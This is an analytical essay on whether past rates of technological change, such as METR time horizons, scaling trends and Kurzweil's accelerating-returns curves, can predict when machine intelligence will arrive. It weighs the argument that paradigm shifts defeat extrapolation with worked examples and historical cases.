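# Can rates of technological change predict the arrival of machine intelligence?

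## What a rate-of-change argument claims

A rate-of-change argument predicts when an event will happen. A forecaster picks a quantity that has been improving, works out how fast it has improved, assumes that rate will hold, and calculates the year in which the quantity will reach the level where the event should follow. Some forecasts of machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, take this form. A current example is *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. *Will we have AGI by 2030?* suggests that extending existing trends by one to five years could be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more common name for much the same goal.

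Critics object that machine intelligence would need new basic ideas, and that the pace of progress on old ideas cannot predict when new ones will arrive. TechTalks' *Is it time to retire futurism?* (2022) bluntly argues that measuring speed is worth little to someone who knows neither the destination nor the route. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) treats prominent debates about the future of AI as philosophical disagreements over how technology changes, rather than over the technologies themselves. That is a good reason to examine the argument first through an invented case, where opinions about a particular AI system cannot influence the analysis.

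### The four parts

The argument needs a measure with a past trend, a rule for extending the trend, a threshold, and a bridging claim.

The measure and the rule are ordinary tools of technology forecasting. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that used trend extrapolation, which means fitting a line or curve to past data and extending it into the future. They note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Extrapolation produces only a number for some future year. To predict an event from that number, the forecaster also has to say which value of the measure counts (the threshold) and why reaching it would bring the event about (the bridging claim).

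Now the invented case. Some score of machine ability has doubled every year for as long as anyone has kept it. Call today's level 1, and suppose that machine intelligence arrives when the score reaches 1,000. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so the event is due in about ten years. More generally, if the measure doubles every D years, stands at M today and has its threshold at T, the wait in years is

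D × log₂(T / M)

which in this case comes to 9.97.

Mistakes in the inputs do not all cost the same. If the true threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the event slips by only 3.3 years. If the true doubling time is two years instead of one, the wait grows from ten years to twenty. The wrong rule is far worse. The score gained 0.5 over the past year, and a forecaster who expected it to gain another 0.5 every year, instead of doubling, would put the event 1,998 years away. Nobody would draw a straight line through a long run of clean doublings, of course, but real records are often short and noisy, and then the choice of curve is a matter of judgement. (The inventor Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known forecaster of this school, draws his curves across whole successions of technologies.)

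One real argument with all four parts uses the time horizon, a measure introduced by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI system completes on its own half the time, measured by how long skilled humans need for the task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND Corporation report that was drafted mostly by language models and directed, checked and revised by human researchers. It gives the trend as a doubling roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The rule is to continue that doubling. The threshold is a week-long task, which the longer-run trend reaches in the late 2020s, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if a recent acceleration persists. The bridging claim is that AI agents able to do week-long pieces of work could start to automate AI research itself, with each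 generation of systems speeding up work on the next. Sarma and colleagues write that crossing the threshold would "potentially" unlock this loop. They are right to hedge, because data on time horizons cannot establish whether week-long capability would start it.

Forecasters often leave the bridging claim unstated. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a line which has held steady for many years will often hold for another year or two. Its objection is that extending the line doesn't show what an AI will be able to do. Anyone can extend the line for perplexity, a score of how badly a language model predicts text, but nobody knows in advance which perplexity corresponds to which strength at chess, let alone to any broader ability.

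### Three ways to miss the date

Even if the threshold and the bridging claim are both sound, the forecast can go wrong because the measure can jump, change slope, or stop mattering.

Forecasters call a jump in level a discontinuity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures its size by how many years early the progress came. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that had been gaining two units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If a new method raises the doubling score 32-fold in one year, it delivers five years of progress in one. That is a discontinuity of four years, and the event comes in year six instead of year ten. The same 32-fold jump in a measure that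 had been growing 5 per cent a year would be a discontinuity of about 70 years. The size of a discontinuity therefore depends on the earlier growth rate as well as the size of the jump, and even a major invention may produce only a small discontinuity if the trend is already very fast. AI Impacts is interested only in discontinuities of ten years or more, and some of those it found in history exceed a thousand years.

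After a pure jump, progress continues at the old pace from a higher level, whereas a change of slope alters the pace from then on. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives clear historical examples of changes in slope. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles an hour each year until the 1956 flight of the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, and by 129 a year afterwards. In the invented case, if the doubling time lengthens to two years from year three onward, the event moves from year ten to about year seventeen. If it shortens to six months, the event comes midway through year seven.

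A change in the rate of progress is hard to recognise at first, because one surprising data point could be a jump, the start of a faster trend, or noise. AI Impacts therefore adopted the convention of keeping the old rate as its best guess after a single discontinuity and starting a new trend only after two in a row.

Slopes can also change gradually, and the standard picture of this is the S-curve, also called a logistic curve or sigmoid. Its formula is

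f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k sets how fast the early growth is, and t₀ is the inflection point, the moment when the curve stands at half its ceiling and climbs fastest. Long before t₀ the formula is almost exactly an exponential with a doubling time of (ln 2)/k. Long after it, the curve is flat. Here is the invented score again, doubling yearly at the start, with no ceiling and with two different ceilings.

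| Years from now | No ceiling | Ceiling at 2,000 | Ceiling at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 677 | 336 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1,885 | 493 |

The score passes the threshold in year eleven, a year late, if the ceiling is 2,000, and never passes it if the ceiling is 500. After five years the three versions are within 6 per cent of one another, which is well within the error of most real measurements, so somebody fitting curves to the early data could not tell which version had produced it.

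Some limits on growth come from the measure rather than the technology. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rose from about 44 per cent in 2020 to over 86 per cent by 2024. Accuracy nearly doubled in that time, but it cannot double again because the scale ends at 100 per cent.

The oddest of the three failures is when the measure stops mattering, because the forecast itself may still be accurate. Dosi and Yu (2018), in *Capabilities Accumulation and Development*, give the example of electronic valves, the glass vacuum tubes used in radios and early computers. Engineers improved valves along a few dimensions, including heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. When solid-state components such as the transistor arrived, heat loss became relatively less important and miniaturisation enormously more so.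 A forecast of heat loss in valves could have been exactly right and still have been almost no help in predicting the future of electronics. Anyone who tracks the measure will eventually notice a jump or a new slope, but to notice that the measure no longer matters, they would have to watch something else.

### Paradigms

The valve story is also a story about a paradigm, the idea on which the critics rest most of their case.

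The word "paradigm" in its present sense comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, a paradigm is a set of achievements that a scientific community accepts for a time as its model of good work. It determines what scientists should observe, which questions they should ask and what an answer looks like. Under a paradigm, scientists do what Kuhn called normal science, solving the puzzles it supplies, and their results accumulate. Some results, called anomalies, do not fit the paradigm. When there are enough of them, the community may abandon the old model for another in a scientific revolution, or paradigm shift.

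Twenty years later, the economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to technology. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), he wanted to explain what steers technical change. According to the STEPS Centre's summary of the same title, he was dissatisfied both with theories in which market demand drives technology and with theories in which technology advances regardless of the economy.

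As Dosi and Yu restate it, a technological paradigm is a shared understanding of how a technology works and which problems are worth solving. It rests on selected principles from natural science and includes a view of what users need and criteria for judging which products are better. Because engineers working in a paradigm agree on all this, they improve the technology in roughly constant directions for long periods. Dosi calls such a path a trajectory. In microelectronics, the density of chips, the speed of computation and the cost of storing a bit have improved together along an exponential path. Aircraft followed two trajectories, one civilian and one military, with similarly regular trade-offs between power, weight, speed and range.

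According to the theory, extrapolation works when many people are solving the same kind of problem in the same way, which keeps the trend line straight. It can fail when the paradigm changes, because the trajectory generally changes too. Peine (2006), in *Technological paradigms revisited*, argues that innovation researchers adopted Kuhn's idea of revolutions, or a picture of technology as a body of knowledge, but never made full use of his account of normal progress. That account matters at least as much to forecasters, because normal progress produces the trends they extrapolate.

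Dosi and Yu call every advance along an existing trajectory "normal", however large or fast it is, and reserve the term "radical innovation" for advances tied to a new paradigm. They say major discontinuities *tend* to accompany changes of paradigm, which leaves room for either occurring without the other.

Writers also differ on how large a paradigm is. Dosi had fairly small units in mind, such as the semiconductor or the internal combustion engine, while other economists treat whole constellations of these as one paradigm. The term is just as loose in AI. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists landmarks on the road to today's large language models (the systems behind chatbots): neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in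 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. Readers could count these as six paradigms or as one. The claim that machine intelligence needs a new paradigm therefore means little until the person making it says how new. Dosi and Yu also admit that there isn't always a clean break between paradigms, since normal advances sometimes mix with new sources of knowledge.

### Output, resources and the two claims

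Apart from book production, every measure so far has tracked output, meaning what a technology can do. Time horizons, airspeed records and exam scores are all output measures. Resource measures, which also show trends, track what goes into the research, such as computing power, money, researchers and data. Chollet estimates in *The Singularity is not coming* that the world's population of scientists doubled roughly every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew something like tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. The computing power used to train leading AI systems has grown much faster, about four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues.

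Measures of input and output are easy to confuse. Chollet points out that the average scientist's paper count is unlikely to change much, so the total number of papers, which looks like a measure of output, mostly follows the number of scientists. A given quantity of resources also doesn't determine the output. Sarma and colleagues treat thresholds defined by computing power as crude because two systems trained with the same amount can differ in ability.

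The distinction concerns what the forecaster measures. A forecaster can make a rate-of-change argument about computing power as easily as about exam scores, by extending the trend until it reaches, say, an estimate of the computation that a human brain performs. Such an argument has the same four parts as any other rate-of-change argument.

The dispute over predicting when machine intelligence will arrive is mainly about two claims. The first is that past rates of progress cannot predict the date, because machine intelligence would be a paradigm shift or would need one. The second is that forecasters would do better to track research resources and progress toward understanding intelligence. Critics of extrapolation may offer the second claim as a remedy for the problem the first identifies, but each needs its own evidence. The essay in Astral Codex Ten denies the first claim, arguing that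 the current trend is the best guide even if a new paradigm turns out to be necessary.

A person can also consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, holding that neither trend lines nor budgets and half-finished theories can date a paradigm shift. If Anyone Builds It comes close to this position, although it objects to trend lines because the bridging claim is missing, not because of paradigm shifts. It declines to predict either when somebody will train an AI with 10²⁷ arithmetic operations or what would happen if somebody did.

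## The argument that paradigm shifts defeat extrapolation

The claim that paradigm shifts defeat extrapolation compresses several steps, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. A trend persists because the process that produces it persists.
2. A paradigm shift replaces that process with a different one.
3. Data from before the shift carry no information about when it will come or how large its effect will be.
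4. Machine intelligence requires a paradigm shift.
5. Therefore no past rate of progress can date machine intelligence.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. If machine intelligence can't arrive until a paradigm shift occurs, and nobody can learn anything about the timing of that shift from past data, then nobody can learn the date of machine intelligence from that data either. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to make premise 3 believable, but they fall well short of proving it, because they are equally true whether a process ends without warning or after years of visible decline.

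### Trends and the processes behind them

Premise 1 fits the trajectories that Dosi described within a single paradigm, but it is less convincing for a trend that spans many technologies. Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over as each one levels off, so that the overall exponential trend continues. If he is right, premise 1 is false for the trends he cares about.

Output can also grow steadily while the process behind it changes a great deal. Fisher and Severini cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors suggesting that research productivity, roughly the progress a field gets from a given amount of research effort, may be halving every 13 years. If so, a field has to double its effort every 13 years to keep progressing at a constant rate. After 52 years it would need sixteen times its original effort, but a graph of output would not show that increase.

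A rate-of-change argument needs output to keep growing, and output can grow at the old rate for as long as extra effort makes up for the lost research productivity. Fisher and Severini are therefore too quick to present the estimate as a problem for believers in exponential progress, who they think would expect research productivity to double instead. The estimate does mean that anyone who extends the line is also relying on effort continuing to grow.

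The difficulty with premise 2 is that a shift might replace only part of the old process. Many people who think AI needs new ideas don't expect researchers to start again from nothing. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp of "paradigm shift advocates" who consider deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, a sound foundation but not enough on its own. One of them is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and Turing Award laureate. He argues that language models that write text one piece at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. His proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it.

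If LeCun is right, forecasters could no longer rely on trends specific to language models. They could presumably still use trends in chips and data centres, since a new kind of neural network would need those too. Premise 2 is therefore a matter of degree, and more of the old record stays relevant if the shift is mild.

### Popper and the wheel

Premise 3 has a philosophical precedent in Karl Popper's attack on historicism, his name for the approach to social science that aims to predict history. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper conceded in a new preface to the 1957 book edition of *The Poverty of Historicism* that his original arguments had shown historicism to be a poor method but had not refuted it. He said he had since found a refutation. He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict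 the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

An article in Mises Wire identifies the second step as the key one. The argument for that step is that anyone who could fully predict tomorrow's knowledge would already have it, so it would not be tomorrow's knowledge. According to *Historical Laws*, a 1959 essay in *Partisan Review*, Popper rejected the predictions both of thinkers who apply the methods of physics to society and of those who want a separate method for history.

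Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A person in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just done so. *The Hard Problem of Future of Science*, a post on a University of Turku blog, argues similarly that anyone in 1901 who predicted the general theory of relativity in the necessary detail would have had to know Einstein's field equations, so nobody would have needed to formulate them later.

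Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks has since made the same charge against technology forecasters, accusing Kurzweil and others of unscientific historicism.

### Knowing when without knowing what

MacIntyre's story shows that nobody can fully describe a new invention before someone has thought of it, but not whether anybody can predict that an invention of some kind will arrive by a given date. Even Rescher, who thinks future knowledge is largely inscrutable today, sees no inherent problem in predicting that someone will make a certain discovery, though he rules out knowing its nature in advance (*The problem of future knowledge*, 2012).

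Suppose a locksmith has to open a safe with an unknown four-digit combination. There are 10,000 possibilities, and each takes ten seconds to try. She can promise to have the safe open within 28 hours, and on average it will take her about 14. As MacIntyre's argument implies, she can't say what the combination is before the search is over, but she doesn't need to know it to estimate how long the search will take.

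The locksmith can predict when she will open the safe because she knows how many possibilities there are, that one of them is right, and how fast she can try them. AI researchers lack this information. Rescher makes a similar contrast using gold and oil. Geologists can estimate how much of either remains undiscovered because they know the extent of the earth, but nobody has a comparable way to measure undiscovered knowledge. The safe example therefore shows that logic doesn't rule out predicting the date of a discovery. Whether people know enough to predict when the next paradigm will come is an empirical question, and any estimate has to rest on available evidence.

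The wheel is also a poor match for machine intelligence because MacIntyre's character had to describe the wheel's design, and that design was the invention. The usual definitions of machine intelligence specify the work the machine can do and leave its mechanism open. Someone in the Stone Age could likewise have predicted a device that lets one person move a load that then took ten, without inventing it. Sarma and colleagues note that science fiction explored cyberspace and ubiquitous social media before either existed. Its writers described what people would do with these technologies without having to know how to build them.

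An old mailing-list post illustrates how far the two kinds of prediction can come apart. McCabe (2008), in *Singularity Objections*, answered the complaint that extending graphs proves nothing about AI. His reply was that the case rested on growing computing power and better brain research, and did not depend on Kurzweil's graphs. The routes he thought promising were reverse-engineering the brain, with molecular nanotechnology as a possible help, and programs that would evolve a mind without anyone needing to understand how it worked. Large language models trained on text were not on his list. McCabe was right that more computing power would help AI along, and he largely missed the form the help would take. (This is no vindication of his broader forecast, since he also called artificial intelligence likely in the "near future".)

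Premise 3, that past data carry no information about the shift, is a very strong claim. *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies* argues that predictive arguments give evidence for their conclusions but don't prove them. On that view, a trend can be weak evidence about a date. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, also discussed where Popper's critique goes too far. Premise 3 is much easier to believe if it is weakened to "past data carry *little* information about the shift". But then the conclusion must be weakened too, to the claim that past rates give only a rough date, which many forecasters would accept.

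### Does machine intelligence need a shift?

Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. One side points to scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls regularly as developers add computing power and data. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and their defenders see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. These defenders also take the wide range of tasks large models can do as a sign that the models are learning something general.

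Their opponents reply that current systems lack basic capacities such as causal reasoning, and that data will run short. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up all high-quality public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032, although developers may be able to substitute synthetic data.

Neither side has decisive evidence. Scaling laws track only a model's error, so they need a bridging claim just as perplexity does. Sarma and colleagues, on the other side, cite failures on unfamiliar problems and in multistep reasoning, but they rely on a study from 2024, which is old for AI. They also say that researchers disagree over whether such failures are fundamental limits or problems that further scaling will fix. They expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, and from whether the resulting models can handle tasks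 that are really new to them.

Premise 4 also conflicts somewhat with premise 3. The claim that machine intelligence will need a new paradigm is a prediction about future science, so a critic who thinks future science is inscrutable should hesitate to make it. *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* describes a related problem, which is that people who forecast science have to trust present science while supposing that a different science may replace it. A critic can avoid the conflict by proving that current methods have a hard limit, since the proof doesn't require knowing what lies beyond that limit. A list of things that current systems do badly is much weaker support for the claim that a new paradigm is needed.

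The argument can fail even if premise 4 is true. Suppose machine intelligence does need a new paradigm, and that AI systems on the present trend become good enough at research to find it. The old trend would then help to date the shift, and premise 3 would be false. To rule this out, a critic has to add the premise that current systems cannot invent their own replacements. Sarma and colleagues report that some critics believe this, on the grounds that the necessary breakthroughs take creative leaps that current systems cannot reliably make. The argument as usually stated omits this premise, which may be the most important one.

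None of the main camps has answered the argument in numbered form, so the table's entries on what each would reject are inferences from the descriptions in Sarma and colleagues and in Fisher and Severini.

| Camp | Premise it rejects | Its view | Date it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and his followers | 1 | The overall trend outlives each technology | Kurzweil: mid-2040s, for the merger of human and machine intelligence |
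| Scaling maximalists | 4 | Current architectures suffice, with incremental improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | 3, and 2 in part | Targeted innovations will build on deep learning | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | 3, by implication | Deep learning has fundamental limits | 2050s or later |
| Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden | None | Long-term technological predictions are meaningless or a poor use of effort | None |

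Most people who accept premise 4 still give dates. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and added that it could take much longer. If past data carried no information about paradigm shifts, it is hard to see what such estimates could be based on.

One alternative to extrapolation is expert judgement, but it may not be independent of the trend lines. Fisher and Severini examine Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which rejected Kurzweil's style of argument and relied on expert surveys instead. They suspect that many of the experts had already absorbed the same exponential thinking. The later survey had a response rate of 31 per cent, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. These figures are a good reason to worry that the sample was unrepresentative, but they don't show how the respondents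 arrived at their dates, so they don't confirm the suspicion.

### Two recent versions of the criticism

Sarma and colleagues state the objection mildly in their 2026 review. They write that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus that might fundamentally change the trajectory. They include this in a list of limitations and offer no new test of it. They describe their work as a synthesis, not a systematic review.

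They also list strengths of extrapolation. It uses observable data, similar methods did reasonably well with Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), and forecasters can check several independent trends against one another. Their own analysis largely assumes that investment, scaling and improvement will continue, and they warn that another AI "winter", a long slump in research, would change the outlook. They accept that extrapolation cannot predict breaks, but they don't conclude that it is useless. That seems right, since it can still work well in years when no break occurs. They want monitoring systems that can detect a discontinuity as well as extend a trend, which would at least shorten the time forecasters spend relying on a trend that has ended.

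Fisher and Severini go much further, using historical evidence, although they too present no new data. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. He later extended the law to thought, which he believed progressed as regularly as anything in physics, and wrongly predicted that by 2025 at the latest the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

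Their other main example is a forecast by Theodore Modis, who thinks Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional, but his mistake is a warning that adding a ceiling to the graph doesn't make extrapolation safe, because the forecaster still has to estimate how high the ceiling is.

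Fisher and Severini chose these two forecasts to make a point, so the examples don't show how often extrapolation fails. Their more general objection is that curves drawn through all of history rest on circular reasoning, because the great breakthroughs drive the curve, yet the forecaster also needs the curve to explain the breakthroughs.

The paradigm-shift argument is a serious problem for Adams and Kurzweil, but much less so for someone who extends a time-horizon trend by two years. Fisher and Severini claim that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must assume that the historical process will stay relatively unchanged over the long term. But a forecaster who extends a trend to 2028 only has to assume that it will last until then.

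### Sooner as well as later

People mostly use the paradigm argument to argue for later arrival dates, but nothing in its premises favours later dates over earlier ones. If past data carry no information about when a shift will come, they are as compatible with a shift next spring as with one in 2090.

In the invented case, a jump or a plateau could already move the event to either side of year ten. If a new paradigm is necessary, there is no longer a reason to single out year ten, and the event could come in year three or year sixty. Someone persuaded by the argument should therefore widen their range of dates at both ends.

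A critic who argues that machine intelligence is decades away because it needs a new paradigm must also show, for instance, that paradigm shifts are rare or take a long time to produce results. Either claim may well be true, but the evidence for it would have to come from the record of past shifts, and a critic who accepts premise 3 cannot consistently use that record.

Experts have sometimes expected a technology to arrive later than it did. Rescher recalls that when the chemist Frederick Soddy speculated in print about atomic bombs, Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, responded that any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap was highly improbable. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in 1945, eight years before Millikan died.

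## How a trend can outlast the technologies that produce it

The trends Kurzweil extends have already continued through several paradigm shifts, which is his answer to the claim that such a shift ends a trend. If past shifts helped produce the data, then the data carry some information about future shifts, contrary to what critics say.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, defines a paradigm as a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip to make computers more powerful. He expects progress under any one method to follow an S-curve. When a method exhausts its potential, engineers switch to another, which follows its own S-curve, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential trend.

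Computing is his main evidence. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how much speed $1,000 would buy. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum-tube computers, transistor computers, and the integrated circuits to which Moore's Law applies. Speed per dollar kept growing through all four changeovers, and the growth accelerated, with a doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

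He also offers a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge improves computers in proportion, and better computers add to knowledge in proportion:

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V

Together these give dW/dt = C₁C₂W, whose solution is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, then the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth and uses it to explain why the doubling time kept shortening. (The solution he prints for that case simplifies to an exponential of t², which is slower, but solving his equations correctly does give a double exponential.)

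This model includes no paradigms or ceilings, so it is a separate argument for the exponential trend from the one about S-curves. Its exponential growth comes entirely from the assumption that doubling knowledge doubles the rate at which new knowledge arrives. If discoveries get harder, so that doubling the rate takes four times the knowledge, then knowledge (W) grows only with the square of time, and its doubling time keeps getting longer.

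Kurzweil further claims that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles about every decade. This is how he fits something like 20,000 years of progress, at the pace of the year 2000, into the twenty-first century. (A plain doubling every decade gives about 14,800 years, but he expects the acceleration to accelerate too.)

Kurzweil's own history of computing fits this claim badly. Computing went through four paradigms between the 1890 US census and the integrated circuit of around 1958, which is about 17 years each. He then expected Moore's Law, the fifth, to last about sixty years, ending by 2019 at the latest. The last paradigm was therefore the longest, and growth was fastest during it, even though Kurzweil treats the rate of paradigm shifts and the overall rate of progress as the same thing.

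### Choosing the milestones

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier suspected that the exponential trends came from the choice of data points. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (Lanier, 2000), he observes that a pessimist could choose Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions as evidence that space exploration was winding down. He also imagines a "Kurzweilosaurus" that watches dinosaurs get bigger and predicts descendants tall enough to touch the moon.

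Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replies that adding more machines to his graphs makes the trends clearer. He says no calculator from 1901 will turn out to beat a computer from 2001 on price and performance. On the dinosaurs, he argues that a bigger body may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper computing is always an advantage.

That is a good defence of the computing graph, because anyone can look up another old machine and add it. It doesn't work for Kurzweil's charts that run from the origin of life to the computer, because there is no catalogue of all the important events in history to sample fairly.

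Modis, who fitted the S-curve to internet adoption, is an awkward witness here, since Kurzweil used his data. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, is frank about their quality. Only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. One reached him without dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. Modis pooled 302 milestones into 28 clusters and assumed that all 28 mattered about equally, with importance defined as

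importance = change introduced × time until the next milestone

If every milestone is equally important, the change at each one is one divided by the gap that follows it. A cluster of recent dates therefore counts as accelerating change by definition. But people remember recent events better than remote ones. For example, someone told Modis that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones. He admits that this bias alone could explain the whole pattern.

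The same data also support very different forecasts. Modis's exponential fit put the next milestone in 2009 and endless change soon after 2022, while his S-curve fit, which was only slightly better, put the next one in 2033. Writing in 2012, he saw no obvious candidate for 2009 and counted that against the exponential. (Modern deep learning, which Astral Codex Ten dates to 2010, was perhaps too new to look like a milestone.)

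Kevin Drum, a blogger who broadly agreed with Kurzweil, found a different problem in a chart from Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. The chart plots the gaps between major events against how long ago they happened, with both scales logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, which stops about thirty years before the book appeared. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that it implied world-changing inventions should now be arriving about a week apart.

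Kevin Kelly took this further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argues that a chart of this kind will always place the singularity, the point at which change becomes too fast for people to follow, at the time the chart is drawn, so Benjamin Franklin would have found it in 1800.

The geometry supports his argument. A straight line of the relevant slope means that each gap takes up a fixed share of the time left before the present. If the share is a half and the starting point is 200 years ago, the gaps are 100 years, 50, 25 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit in before today. They converge on today because the forecaster chose today as the zero of the time axis. As a rough check, each gap in Modis's list from the first cities onward takes up between 41 and 90 per cent of the time then left until 2000. With the end point moved to 1800 and the later milestones dropped,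 the range is 45 to 93 per cent, so Franklin's chart would have looked much the same.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He says a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear, and even then must check that the paradigms needed to continue the trend are available and will not saturate. Kurzweil is right about the axes, but his reply reduces his most dramatic chart to evidence that change has sped up in the past. It also means that a forecaster cannot rely on the line alone and has to examine the next technology.

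### From hardware to intelligence

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to succeed flat chips, and in 2001 he knew of dozens of projects working on them. In his essay, he estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that $1,000 would buy that much processing power around 2023. These estimates don't predict when anyone would know what software to run on such a machine.

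The computer scientist Drew McDermott challenged the argument on AI specifically in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), a reply in the same journal, finds his case against a runaway of self-improving machines unconvincing. It also describes Kurzweil's route, which relies on emulating the human brain, as one plausible scenario among others.

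Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. In his view, getting the software requires people to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. He thought a detailed understanding by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science.

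Kurzweil agrees with some of this. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". In his answer to Lanier, he estimated that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years, while hardware doubles every year. If machine intelligence needed a thousandfold gain in both, the hardware would be ready in ten years and the software in sixty. He proposed to avoid this delay by copying the brain. In 2006 he expected researchers to work out the principles of its several hundred regions by about 2026, but today's leading AI systems did not come from that work.

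Kurzweil gave a better answer in the letters pages of *Commentary*, to a critic who said that his law did not apply to understanding cognition. He pointed to a group at Google whose program had learned to translate between English and Arabic from large collections of parallel texts, though nobody on the team spoke Arabic. If machines can learn what their makers don't understand, hardware matters more than Allen allowed.

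A post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, points out that exponential improvement in the inputs to computer chess produced only linear improvement in playing strength. Computing power can follow a smooth trend through five paradigms while the performance it produces improves much more slowly.

### Multiplying S-curves

Successive S-curves produce an exponential only if each new technology multiplies the capability that came before it. If a new technology arrives every few years and each adds the same fixed amount, total capability rises in a straight line.

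Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a theorem about the multiplying case. They take k technologies, each of them a sigmoid with a ceiling of 1, and space the inflection points evenly at a distance α of at least 2. Capability at time x is the product:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

The easiest way to see what this does is to look at proportional growth. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The growth rate of a single sigmoid is 1 − σ, which is close to 1 long before the inflection point, one half at it, and close to 0 long afterwards. So

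growth rate of f = Σ [1 − σ(x − iα)] ≈ the number of technologies not yet saturated

The theorem makes this precise in three phases. Before x = 0, capability stays within a factor of five of a pure exponential that grows as e^(kx). Between the first inflection point and the last, it follows roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

which still rises quickly but loses speed each time another technology levels off. After the last inflection point, capability is already at least a quarter of its final ceiling and has almost nowhere to go.

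If five technologies would each double capability every 35 months on their own, together they double it every 7 months. As they saturate one by one, the doubling time lengthens to about 9 months, then 12, 17.5 and 35, and growth dies away after the last one saturates. Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential progress will end if breakthroughs stop.

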